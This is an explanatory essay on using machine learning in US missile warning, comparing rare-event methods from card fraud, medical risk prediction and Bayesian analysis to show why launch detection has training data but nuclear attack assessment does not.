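# Lessons for nuclear attack detection from rare-event machine learning in fraud, medicine, aviation and autonomous driving

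## Rare events, false alarms and missile warning

Missile warning means detecting missile launches and telling a government within minutes whether they threaten it. The United States has run a worldwide system for this since the Cold War, with infrared satellites, ground radars and command centers staffed around the clock. Real launches are rare among the signals that reach those centers, and a nuclear missile attack has never happened. Machine learning software picks up patterns from past examples, so that nobody has to write every rule by hand. Engineers who want to add it to the warning system therefore have few or no examples of the event that matters most.

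Other fields have long practice with rare events. Banks look for a few fraudulent payments among many honest ones. Doctors screen people without symptoms for a disease that few of them have. Aviation engineers design against fatal crashes, which most crews will never come close to. Makers of self-driving cars prepare for serious collisions and the unusual road situations that lead to them. The rare events in all four fields have happened, often many thousands of times, and so have missile launches. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, and arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) in missile warning tend to go wrong when they fail to distinguish launches from nuclear attacks.

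### How a warning comes about

Satellites give the first warning of a missile launch. Their infrared sensors detect heat from the missile's engine, which burns for the first minutes of flight. The United States launched the first of these satellites in 1970 under the Defense Support Program. The Space Force retired the program's last two in September 2026, as Albon reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit and more sensors in elliptical orbits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*.

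Ground radars add a second, independent kind of evidence once a missile rises above their horizon. Older radars stand in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, among other places. Combat Forces Command, the part of the Space Force that operates its warning systems, accepted a new radar in Alaska on December 4, 2025.

Software then joins the separate sensor readings into tracks, which are series of readings that might all come from one moving object. Many readings come from things of no interest, since the sensors respond to heat and motion in general. Albon mentions that the old satellites' sensors also picked up forest fires and erupting volcanoes.

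What people do with the tracks is partly secret. The fullest recent public account is by Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. He works through a redacted rulebook that US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear forces, issued in 2011. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. Strategic Command splits the work into three roles:

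- Detection means picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and from satellites already known to be in orbit.
- Discrimination means working out, from such things as launch site and direction, whether the event threatens the United States or its interests.
- Notification means passing the result to command centers: who, what, when and where.

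According to the rulebook, operators can adjust the balance between doing each of the three jobs well and limiting false reports, but they can never eliminate false reports entirely.

The reports go to Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, where the Missile Warning Center (2022) combines satellite and ground data day and night. The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, decides whether the event is valid and warns both governments if it threatens North America. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the routine. When a foreign missile went up, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites, the Pentagon opened a conference call, and the director told everyone on the line whether the launch was a threat. The staff did this regularly because foreign countries often launch missiles.

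How many false reports the military will accept depends on what the warning is for. Troops under fire from short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, so their commanders have adopted "assured" warning, the rulebook's term for reporting fast and accepting more false reports. For warning of a strategic attack on North America, the same rulebook calls for reports that are unambiguous as well as timely. Hayes reads this difference as deliberate, since a false report causes some disruption in the first case and could help start a nuclear war in the second.

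### Launch detection and attack assessment

The chain contains two tasks with completely different supplies of examples. Launch detection means deciding whether a signal comes from a real missile or rocket. Attack assessment means deciding whether the launches are an attack and, if so, what kind.

Launch detection has real positive examples, meaning recordings of actual launches. They come from missile tests, space launches and wars. The old satellites detected Iraqi missiles in 1991, and Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the two constellations together with warning US and Israeli forces of Iran's strikes in April and October 2024, which it calls the largest missile attacks in history. An engineer can collect tracks from launches and from false alarms, then train a program to tell them apart.

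Attack assessment also has positive examples of conventional attacks, but none of a nuclear missile attack. Every launch the system has recorded was a test, a space launch, a conventional strike or something else short of nuclear war, so each is a negative example of nuclear attack. Decades of negative records are useful, but nobody can learn from them alone what a positive would look like in the sensor data or how often a program would miss one.

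### Measuring an alarm

An event is either real or not, and an alarm either sounds or doesn't, so each case has one of four outcomes. A true positive is an alarm over a real event. A false positive is an alarm over nothing. A true negative is silence when nothing happened, and a false negative, or miss, is silence during a real event. Four measures follow from counting cases:

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags: true positives divided by all real events.
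- The false positive rate is the share of non-events that the system wrongly flags: false positives divided by all non-events.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: true positives divided by all alarms.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive before anyone has looked at any evidence.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to mix up. A system that flags 99 percent of real events has a sensitivity of 99 percent, and it may still be that hardly any of its alarms are real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the measures. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

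precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are flagged but not real. When *b* is tiny, the term with (1 − *b*) is almost equal to *f*, so it is much larger than the other term unless *f* is tiny too. The rule is easier to use with odds, because the odds that an alarm is real equal the odds before the alarm multiplied by *s*/*f*.

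### The Space Force's false-track filter

The best public numbers for missile warning come from a press release by Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. In the release, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, Sodders (2023) wrote that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month and receive about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together, these figures imply five or six real events a month. That seems low for a year in which Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, and the two figures may not count quite the same thing. The arithmetic below uses only the ratio, which gives a base rate of 1 in 1,201 among tracks.

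A team under Anita McCorvey, a civilian director at the command, won an internal competition with a proposal to use machine learning to reduce the number of false tracks. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, took on the development. The program compares dozens of features of a track, such as motion, speed and altitude, with operational logs of earlier real and false tracks. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones and discarded no real events. How much this result shows depends on how many of the tracks were real, a number Sodders does not give.

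Taken at face value, the result implies a sensitivity of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.2, because a fifth of the false tracks still get through. With a base rate of 1/1,201, the filter shortens the odds from 1:1,200 to 1:240. Precision rises from 1 in 1,201 (0.08 percent) to 1 in 241 (0.4 percent). Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives a smaller cut of 70 percent, which would leave precision at 1 in 361.

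| Share of false tracks removed | False tracks per real event | Precision | Tracks left per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1 in 1,201 | 6,500 |
| 70% (Northrop Grumman) | 360 | 1 in 361 | about 1,950 |
| 80% (Sodders) | 240 | 1 in 241 | about 1,300 |
| 99.9% (hypothetical) | 1.2 | 1 in 2.2 | about 12 |

So even if a filter passes every real launch and removes four in five false tracks, almost all the tracks that remain are false. For a remaining track to be as likely real as false, the filter would have to remove all but one in 1,200 false tracks, or about 99.92 percent.

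The filter can still be worth building because it saves labor. It cuts the average rate from one track every six or seven minutes to about one every half hour, which gives a tired operator far more time for each. But a single track that passes the filter isn't strong evidence of a missile launch. That evidence has to come from the later steps, which add more sensor readings, radar and human review.

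Descriptions of the filter differ on whether operators see the events it judges to be false. Sodders writes of reducing the number of false events that operators see. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when a track doesn't look like a real missile, the system will flag it and still show it to the operator. An operator could then catch a real launch that the program had wrongly marked as doubtful. If the program instead hides such events, as Sodders's description suggests, that launch might never reach a human. Hiding them saves more work but carries a greater risk, and the public material doesn't make clear which design the Space Force chose.

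It is also unclear whether the filter ever entered service. Sodders gave a target of the second quarter of fiscal 2025 (January to March 2025), and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected operational use to begin in 2025. There appears to be no public announcement that it did. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a November 2026 overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi described the filter only as something Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024. The Space Force may have fielded it without an announcement, made it part of something else or dropped it.

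### AI in missile warning in 2026

A different system did go into operation. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software on September 23, 2025. The software is part of FORGE, the program replacing the ground side of the satellite warning system. Its developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the software makes the system more sensitive, so it finds fainter threats sooner and tracks them longer.

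The claim about AI comes from the company. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command mention better processing, speed and accuracy in their announcements, but not AI. More sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks, as Stengel said when explaining why the filter was necessary. Whether FORGE has raised or lowered the ratio of 1,200 to 1 is not public.

Other uses are still only planned. *The Guardian's Edge*, an early 2026 article from Space Systems Command on how the Space Force sorts its AI projects, lists an application that would tell a warning unit what type of missile it is tracking, but only among applications that "could" exist. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a much broader system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It is meant to combine radar, satellite images,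 live video and classified intelligence reports into one running picture of space and missile threats. It must display data within five seconds of arrival, preferably within two. Each output must come with a confidence score, the reasoning behind it and the origin of the data. DIU would look more favorably on bidders that can make or use synthetic data (artificial examples) to evaluate current and future threats.

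Besides sorting tracks, DIU wants the tool to attribute events to particular "threat actors" and uncover "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. The alerts may go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or directly into automated workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the project to Ukraine and Iran, where overworked crews must quickly decide which incoming missiles to target with scarce interceptors. Those attacks are conventional and provide new examples every week. Bids closed on September 24, so the tool is at most an early prototype.

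### What Mineiro and Scharre disagree about

In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The term covers everything from warning sensors to the radios that would carry a president's order. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, spoke for the motion. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who once led the Pentagon group that wrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, spoke against it.

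In the transcript of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Mineiro argued that the question is already half settled, because AI helps process signals and images for missile warning and the certified warning and assessment systems all use it. She also argued that AI could give a president more time to decide. An intercontinental missile would arrive perhaps 25 to 30 minutes after launch, and any time that software saves in classifying objects and computing flight paths can go to the human decision. She opposed letting a machine release weapons.

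Scharre replied by asking what anyone would train the system on. "Thankfully, we don't have one," he said of a data set for nuclear war. A program may work well in peacetime, and people may come to trust it, but it may then fail in the crisis they bought it for because its training data included nothing like that crisis. He compared such a program with self-driving cars, which improved by driving on the same roads where they would later be used and had accidents along the way. A nuclear command system can't be trained under the real conditions it is meant for, and accidents would be unacceptable.

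Mineiro's claim that AI is already there is probably right by her definition, but it tells us little about how far the military trusts programs that learned their rules from data. She used the definition in US law, which covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by humans. That would include a good deal of ordinary software. Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025) quote the same definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise* and complain that people in the space business often say AI when they mean automation, which simply carries out programmed steps. Agahi, writing almost two years after the debate, describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated and still dependent on people to interpret incoming data.

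Mineiro conceded in her first rebuttal that the data were missing, and hoped they would stay that way. Their closing remarks showed that she and her opponent were partly talking about different tasks. She placed AI early in the chain, in planning, identification and characterization, and said that it becomes "less effective and less appropriate" closer to a decision to strike back. He accepted computer vision for finding and following mobile missile launchers, because people know what the launchers look like and can check the answer, but he called a program that predicts a surprise attack a terrible application. Most of her examples involve launch detection and related tasks, while his worst case involves attack assessment.

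Disagreement remains about the middle of the chain. Scharre also objected to AI in "information that feeds into the decision-making" if that information might look different in a crisis, and launch classification is such information. Positive examples exist, but they come from tests, space launches and regional wars. Nobody has recorded hundreds of intercontinental missiles launching at once while an enemy tries to blind the sensors. Scharre also doubted that the minutes saved would be worth much if a president didn't know whether to trust the system's output. Mineiro didn't answer that directly, but said she was confident that the Pentagon would integrate the technology responsibly. When the moderator asked whether one could always trace who was responsible for a faulty AI input, she said no.

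Scharre's flat claim that humans can respond to novel conditions and AI can't has aged badly, because it was a generalization about the systems of early 2025. His point about data doesn't depend on that claim. Even if a far more capable program could reason sensibly about a situation it had never met, there would be no real attacks from which to calculate its sensitivity to nuclear attack, so its owners would have to take that sensitivity on trust.

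The same gap makes Bayes' rule hard to apply. Suppose an assessment program never misses an attack and mistakes only one harmless launch in 10,000 for one. Its alarms would be right about 9 percent of the time if one launch in 100,000 opened a nuclear attack, and about 91 percent of the time if one in 1,000 did. Nobody can measure which rate is closer to the truth, and the rate surely changes between a quiet week and a confrontation, so it has to come from judgment outside the program. Scharre's example of such judgment was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 doubted an alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as a surprise attack.

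Satellite operators face a milder form of the problem. They handle many thousands of close approaches between objects in orbit but seldom learn which would have ended in a collision if nobody had moved. Frakes and colleagues give this as the main reason automatic collision avoidance still uses classic deterministic algorithms, which compute risk by fixed rules, rather than AI. Missile warning can use such algorithms for part of its work, since the landing point of a missile in free flight can be calculated from physics. The intent of the people who launched it can't be calculated this way, and DIU's request for predicted threat behaviors covers some of that too.

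## Reweighting the data and setting the alarm threshold

Engineers who have only a few positive examples often begin by changing how much those examples count. Card fraud is a good example because a large set of real payments is public. It covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. The machine learning group of the Université Libre de Bruxelles and the payment company Worldline released the data, with most details disguised to protect customers. There are 578 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, which is a severe class imbalance, meaning that one class has far fewer examples than the other.

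A program that never raised an alarm would be right about the 284,315 honest payments and wrong about the 492 frauds, so its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, would be 99.83 percent. A program that caught 400 of the frauds but wrongly flagged 1,000 honest payments would make 1,092 mistakes instead of 492, so its accuracy would be only 99.62 percent. Most banks would still much prefer it. Missile warning has the same problem. With 1,200 false tracks for every real event, a filter that rejected every track would be 99.92 percent accurate.

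Many learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy, which can produce a program that never raises an alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains that such a model in effect raises an alarm only when it estimates the probability of the event at 50 percent or more. If the event is rare and hard to recognize, hardly any cases reach that threshold. Elkan's extreme example is the decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. A widely used program for growing these trees then pruned the branches that didn't seem to improve accuracy. When positives were rare, it often pruned the tree to a single node, which put every case in the common class.

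A lopsided ratio doesn't have to cause this, because an algorithm could separate frauds from honest payments at almost any ratio if the two looked nothing alike. *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) cites earlier research in which performance fell mainly when imbalance was combined with heavy overlap between the classes. Performance also falls when the rare class breaks up into small, dissimilar groups, and when there are too few positives to learn from. Reweighting can change the ratio, but it can't add new kinds of fraud to the data.

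### Four ways to make rare cases count

Undersampling means dropping negatives at random. To balance the card data, an engineer keeps all 492 frauds and only 492 of the honest payments. Training becomes fast, and a model that never flags fraud no longer scores well, because it is right only half the time. But the engineer has thrown away 99.8 percent of the honest payments, including any unusual ones among them.

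Oversampling instead repeats the positives. Each fraud appears about 578 times, so no data is lost, but the model may learn accidental details of the 492 frauds. Engineers must also set the test data aside before copying anything. Otherwise copies of one fraud end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by memorizing it. SMOTE, a popular variant, creates artificial positives similar to the real ones instead of copying them.

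Class weights have much the same effect as copying the rare examples, without making the data set bigger. During training, an algorithm adds up the penalties for the model's errors and adjusts the model to reduce the total. If each fraud has a weight of 578, an error on one fraud adds as much to the total as the same error on 578 legitimate payments.

The last method leaves the training data unchanged and moves the threshold, which is the score above which the system raises an alarm. Instead of flagging payments when the model puts the probability of fraud above 50 percent, the bank might flag them above 5 percent. This takes seconds, and the bank can change the threshold again the next day without training a new model.

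### What a score means after undersampling

A model trained on a balanced sample gives scores that hold only for that sample. Suppose it gives a payment a score of 90 percent, meaning that similar payments in the sample included nine frauds for every honest one. Each honest payment in the sample stands for about 578 in the original data, so the original data has nine frauds for about every 578 honest payments of this kind. The chance of fraud is therefore 9 in 587, or about 1.5 percent.

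Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the general correction. If *q* is the model's score and β the share of negatives that the engineer kept, the real probability *p* is

*p* = β*q* / (β*q* − *q* + 1).

For the card data, β is 492/284,315, or 0.00173, so a *q* of 0.9 gives a *p* of 0.015. The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. The real odds equal the odds in the sample multiplied by β. This follows from Bayes' rule if the engineer dropped negatives at random, so that the ones kept resemble the ones dropped.

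Political scientists had already met the same problem in data on wars. Gary King and Langche Zeng, in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), worked with pairs of countries observed year by year, hardly any of which were at war. They proposed that researchers collect all the wars but only a sample of the peaceful cases, which saves a great deal of work, and then repair the model afterwards. Their model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors to get the logarithm of the odds. The repair subtracts

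ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

from the model's constant term, where τ is the real share of wars and *ȳ* their share in the sample. If the peaceful cases were dropped at random, this is the same as multiplying the odds by β. King and Zeng also showed that logistic regression tends to understate the probability of a rare event when it has few events to learn from, even at the correct base rate, and they worked out a second correction for that.

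Both corrections require the real base rate. A bank can get it from its records, though it has to wait for customers to report the frauds. Researchers who study wars can get it by counting past wars.

### Rebalancing as a way of moving the threshold

Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples is, in principle, an indirect way of moving the threshold. Suppose a bank wants an alarm whenever the probability of fraud exceeds some value *p*\*, but its algorithm uses a fixed threshold of 50 percent. The bank can multiply the number of negatives (legitimate transactions) in the training data by *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*). For a threshold of 1 percent, it keeps one negative in 99.

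The theorem also works in reverse, so careless rebalancing can set a bad threshold. An engineer who balances the card data and keeps the threshold at 50 percent is choosing to raise an alarm whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 0.17 percent, the base rate. That threshold comes from the ratio of honest payments to frauds, not from what the bank loses by a mistake.

Elkan's way of choosing it starts from the costs. If an alarm over a fraud and silence over an honest payment both cost nothing, then raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). The alarm is the cheaper choice when

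*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold should be a probability of 1 percent. Balancing the card data one to one between fraudulent and legitimate transactions is right for a bank that loses 578 times as much from a missed fraud as from a false alarm.

The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. His figures imply that the bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40 percent for $10, 15 percent for $100 and 4 percent for $1,000. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably honest. No single resampling ratio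 could make the threshold vary with the amount, but a program with reliable probabilities can apply the right threshold to each payment with simple arithmetic. Elkan therefore advises training on the data as they are and then computing the best decision from the probabilities and the costs.

Experiments partly support him. Maloof (2003) tried resampling, threshold changes and cost changes in the same domain in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*. All three methods produced classifiers on the same curve of sensitivity against false positives, so they offered the same trade-offs.

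But resampling can do one thing that moving a threshold can't. A threshold only cuts a ranked list of cases at a different place, whereas a model trained on different data may rank the cases differently, and perhaps better. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked out when to expect this. Undersampling stretches the gaps between low probabilities, so random errors in the model are less likely to swap two neighboring cases. It also leaves less data, which makes the errors larger. The ranking improves if the stretch outweighs the extra error:

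β / (*p* + β(1 − *p*))² > √(ν*ₛ*/ν),

where ν is the variance of the model's estimates with all the data and ν*ₛ* the variance after undersampling. In a simulation with 5 percent positives and 1,000 training sets of 1,000 cases each, full balancing met this condition for 89 percent of the test cases. In that group the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

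That is a big gain, but it comes from a simple model on artificial data. The condition also depends on the true probability of each case, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues conclude that the benefit is hard to predict and that people have to test it.

### What rebalancing does to calibration

Medical statisticians have since tried it many times. Doctors often want a probability they can tell a patient, so calibration matters to them. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a stated risk of 10 percent will have the event. Statisticians also measure discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients with the event above those without it. The usual measure is the chance that a random patient who had the event got a higher score than a random patient who didn't. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

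*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE on logistic regression models, using simulated patients and an ovarian cancer case study. All three methods made the models greatly overestimate risk, and none improved discrimination. They raised sensitivity at the usual threshold, but lowering the threshold of a model trained on the original data gave similar results.

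Logistic regression is an old and rather rigid method, so the result might not have held for newer ones. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the exercise with six algorithms. They simulated 18 situations, in which 50, 20 or 2 percent of patients had the event, and generated 2,000 data sets for each. On every data set they trained 30 models, combining each algorithm with each of four resampling methods and with no resampling. On average, no model trained on resampled data was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on the original data.

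Resampling did the most damage where the event was rarest. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. With 2 percent positives, logistic regression scored 0.02 on the original data and between 0.15 and 0.19 after resampling. Telling every patient that their risk is zero would also have scored 0.02, so the Brier score is a poor test of usefulness when events are rare, but it still shows how far off the resampled models were.

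The effect on discrimination was more mixed. When 2 percent of cases were positive, undersampling raised discrimination from 0.71 to 0.84 for the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and from 0.78 to 0.82 for random forests, which average many decision trees. It slightly lowered discrimination for logistic regression and for XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. So undersampling does improve ranking with some algorithms, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues predicted. But the best resampled model only matched plain logistic regression on the original data, which also reached 0.84.

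*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on real patients. The researchers invited the teams behind several published models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. The test used ten clinical data sets with a total of 605,842 patients. The events ranged from undiagnosed diabetes to death in intensive care, and positive cases made up 1.9 to 34.9 percent of each data set. Balancing the classes one to one changed discrimination by 0.01 or less in the typical comparison, mostly for the worse. The typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

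The correction formula predicts much of this damage. In the diabetes data, one person in 25 had the disease, so training on a balanced sample should inflate the predicted odds 24 times. After undersampling, the XGBoost model's predicted odds were about 30 times too high, but those of the model trained on the original data were already about 20 percent too high. The formula fit the coronary artery data, with 11 percent positives, just as well. Andersen and colleagues compared the raw scores and did not test repairs thoroughly, so their results are strong evidence against using uncorrected scores but weaker evidence that the harm can't be repaired.

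In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derived a correction for models trained on balanced data and tested it in simulations and on a large stroke trial. The correction generally made calibration much better and left discrimination unchanged. Carriero and colleagues had less success when they multiplied each model's odds by the factor that made its average risk correct. This fixed the overall level but often left individual patients with risks that were too extreme. No such adjustment can undo what a model learned from seeing a handful of patients hundreds of times, or restore the data that undersampling discarded.

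Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) supported resampling in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, a study predicting which urology patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days. Of 7,570 patients, 757 did. Six algorithms trained on the original data identified between 0 and 22 percent of them, with the support vector machine identifying none. After resampling, the best model identified 92 percent, and both precision and discrimination rose for most algorithms, but the predicted probabilities were badly inflated. Welvaars and colleagues argued that such a model can still be useful where a hospital only needs to sort patients into high and low risk.

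They are right about the last point, but the gains look too good. After undersampling, logistic regression supposedly had a sensitivity of 66 percent and a precision of 70 percent, although its discrimination was no better than before. Those figures are much more plausible if half the patients in the test group returned than if one in ten did, as among real patients. If half did, the false positive rate was about 28 percent, and precision among real patients would be about 21 percent. The largest gains in discrimination also came from the methods that add artificial patients, whereas plain undersampling barely changed it for several algorithms. Welvaars and colleagues probably scored the models partly on resampled patients.

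The support vector machine that identified no returning patients still had a discrimination of 0.68 on the original data, so it ranked returning patients above the others more often than not. It missed them all because no patient's score exceeded the default threshold. The hospital could have lowered the threshold, and the study doesn't show that resampling would have worked better.

### When two measures disagree

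Discrimination also has a weakness when positives are rare, because it ignores the base rate. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose two fraud models both catch 80 percent of the frauds in the card data, one with a false positive rate of 1 percent and the other with 0.1 percent. Their points almost touch on the ROC chart, but an investigator who has to call the customers would notice the difference. The first model raises about 2,840 false alarms and the second about 280, so 12 percent of the first model's alarms are real, compared with 58 percent of the second's.

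Undersampling can raise the area under the ROC curve while lowering the area under the precision-recall curve. One of Andersen and colleagues' data sets holds 3.7 million blood sugar readings from intensive care, 1.85 percent of them dangerously low. Undersampling raised the ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91 and lowered the precision-recall area from 0.22 to 0.19, probably because the model got better at ranking the many ordinary readings but slightly worse at the top of the list, where the alarms are. The top of the list matters most to a warning center that can follow up only a few cases.

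### Reweighting for launch detection

All of these tools work for launch detection because the Space Force has recordings of both real launches and false tracks. If its engineers balanced the two one to one, they would have to correct the scores by even more than a bank does. The table uses the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false tracks per real event.

| Score from a balanced sample | Real probability of fraud, card data | Real probability of a launch, missile tracks |
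|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 15% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 63% | 45% |

Without the correction, an operator who saw "99 percent" on a screen would think a track was almost certainly real when it was probably false.

The cost rule also works here, at least roughly, because the two errors at this stage are modest enough to compare. Suppose a false track wastes two minutes of an operator's time, and the Space Force considers losing a real launch as bad as wasting 10,000 hours of work. Losing a launch is then 300,000 times as bad as passing on a false track, so the filter should discard a track only if the chance that it is real is below about 1 in 300,000. If the operator can still see the discarded tracks, discarding a real one is less serious and the threshold can be higher.

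But a probability that small is hard to check. Only one in 300,000 tracks with such a score should turn out to be real, and at 6,500 potential events a month, collecting 300,000 tracks with any score would take almost four years. In practice, engineers will probably look for a threshold at which the filter misses no launch on record, as in the Space Force's proof of concept, though it could still miss a launch unlike any on record.

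The base rate of launches also changes. During a missile war, launches may be ten times as common as in a quiet month, with the same number of false tracks. Elkan gives a second theorem for this, which multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. A track with odds of 1 to 240 in the quiet month would then have odds of 1 to 24. He also points out that if the base rate is unknown during training, it's reasonable to train on a balanced set and adjust for the real rate later. The odds from such a model measure how much more common the evidence is among launches than among false tracks, and operators can combine them with any base rate. For a warning system, this is a better reason to balance the data than the hope of higher accuracy.

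Elkan's theorem assumes that only the proportions of launches and false tracks have changed, and that each still looks as it did before. That may not hold in a war, when missiles may be of a new type and arrive in salvos, changing how launches look as well as the base rate. Recordings of the new launches can correct for this, but only after the first missiles have been fired. Lenders face the same problem when they adjust a model of loan defaults to a new default rate. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares several ways of making that adjustment, each of which rests on an assumption about how the population has shifted.

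### Attack assessment without a base rate or a price

Reweighting can't help a model detect a nuclear missile attack, because the data contain no such attacks. Undersampling until the classes are equal would leave an empty data set, oversampling would have nothing to copy, and computing a class weight from the number of attacks would require dividing by zero. King and Zeng could correct a model of rare wars because their data included wars and they could count how often wars occurred. A model trained only on harmless launches will learn to classify every launch as harmless, and no threshold will help if every launch gets the same score. Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of attacks, because it learns what is normal and flags whatever departs from it, but it can't tell an attack from an unusual test.

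The relative harm of false alarms and misses is just as hard to estimate. A threshold of 50 percent is right if the two are equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is 0.1 percent, and if a false alarm is 1,000 times worse, it is 99.9 percent. A false alarm does little harm if it only brings officers into a conference call, but it could kill hundreds of millions of people if it leads a president to launch missiles. Each possible response therefore needs its own threshold.

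The penalty for missing a nuclear attack should be the difference an alarm would have made, not the attack's whole destruction. Elkan found a smaller version of this accounting error in a well-known set of German loan data. The costs supplied with the data treated a refused loan as more expensive if the customer would have repaid it, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way. He recommends measuring all four outcomes from one baseline. Missiles already on their way will arrive whether or not the alarm sounds, so the penalty for a miss depends only on what people could have done with the warning: take shelter, move leaders to safety, or launch before the silos are hit. The value of launching early depends on what one believes about deterrence, which strategists have long disagreed about.

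Probability can still be useful for attack assessment. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck define probability as a degree of belief, so estimating it doesn't require a record of past attacks. They start with a prior belief about how likely an attack is and revise it with each satellite or radar signal, allowing for missed signals and false alerts.

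Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of an attack is 1 in a million, and that a satellite signal is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The signal raises the odds of an attack to about 1 in 1,000. If a radar then gives an independent signal of the same strength, the odds become even.

The main weakness is that little evidence supports the probabilities, which Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck admit may make them "fuzzy". With the same two signals, an analyst who started with a prior of 1 in 20 million would end at about 5 percent, and one who started with 1 in 50,000 would end at about 95 percent. The textbook answer is to average the two priors, but this gives about 91 percent because the larger prior dominates the average. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ask whether such doubts about the probabilities should matter in such a high-stakes decision. A cautious president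 might well want to know that the 91 percent came from two analysts whose priors differed by a factor of 400.

The American warning procedure during the Cold War already included something like a prior. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reconstructed the procedure from unclassified sources, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. When one sensor system indicated a possible attack, NORAD called a first conference, which happened 43 to 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second kind of sensor also indicated one, NORAD called a threat assessment conference, which happened either zero or two times a year. A third kind of conference would have put the decision to the president, but none is known to have taken place.

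In a crisis, the procedure required less evidence from sensors. Barrett and colleagues, in the paper's *Appendix and Supplement*, cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who says that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. High tension counted as a positive sign from intelligence before any missile was launched, so a positive sign from a single sensor was then enough. NORAD also worried that sabotage might disable a sensor, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to count an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

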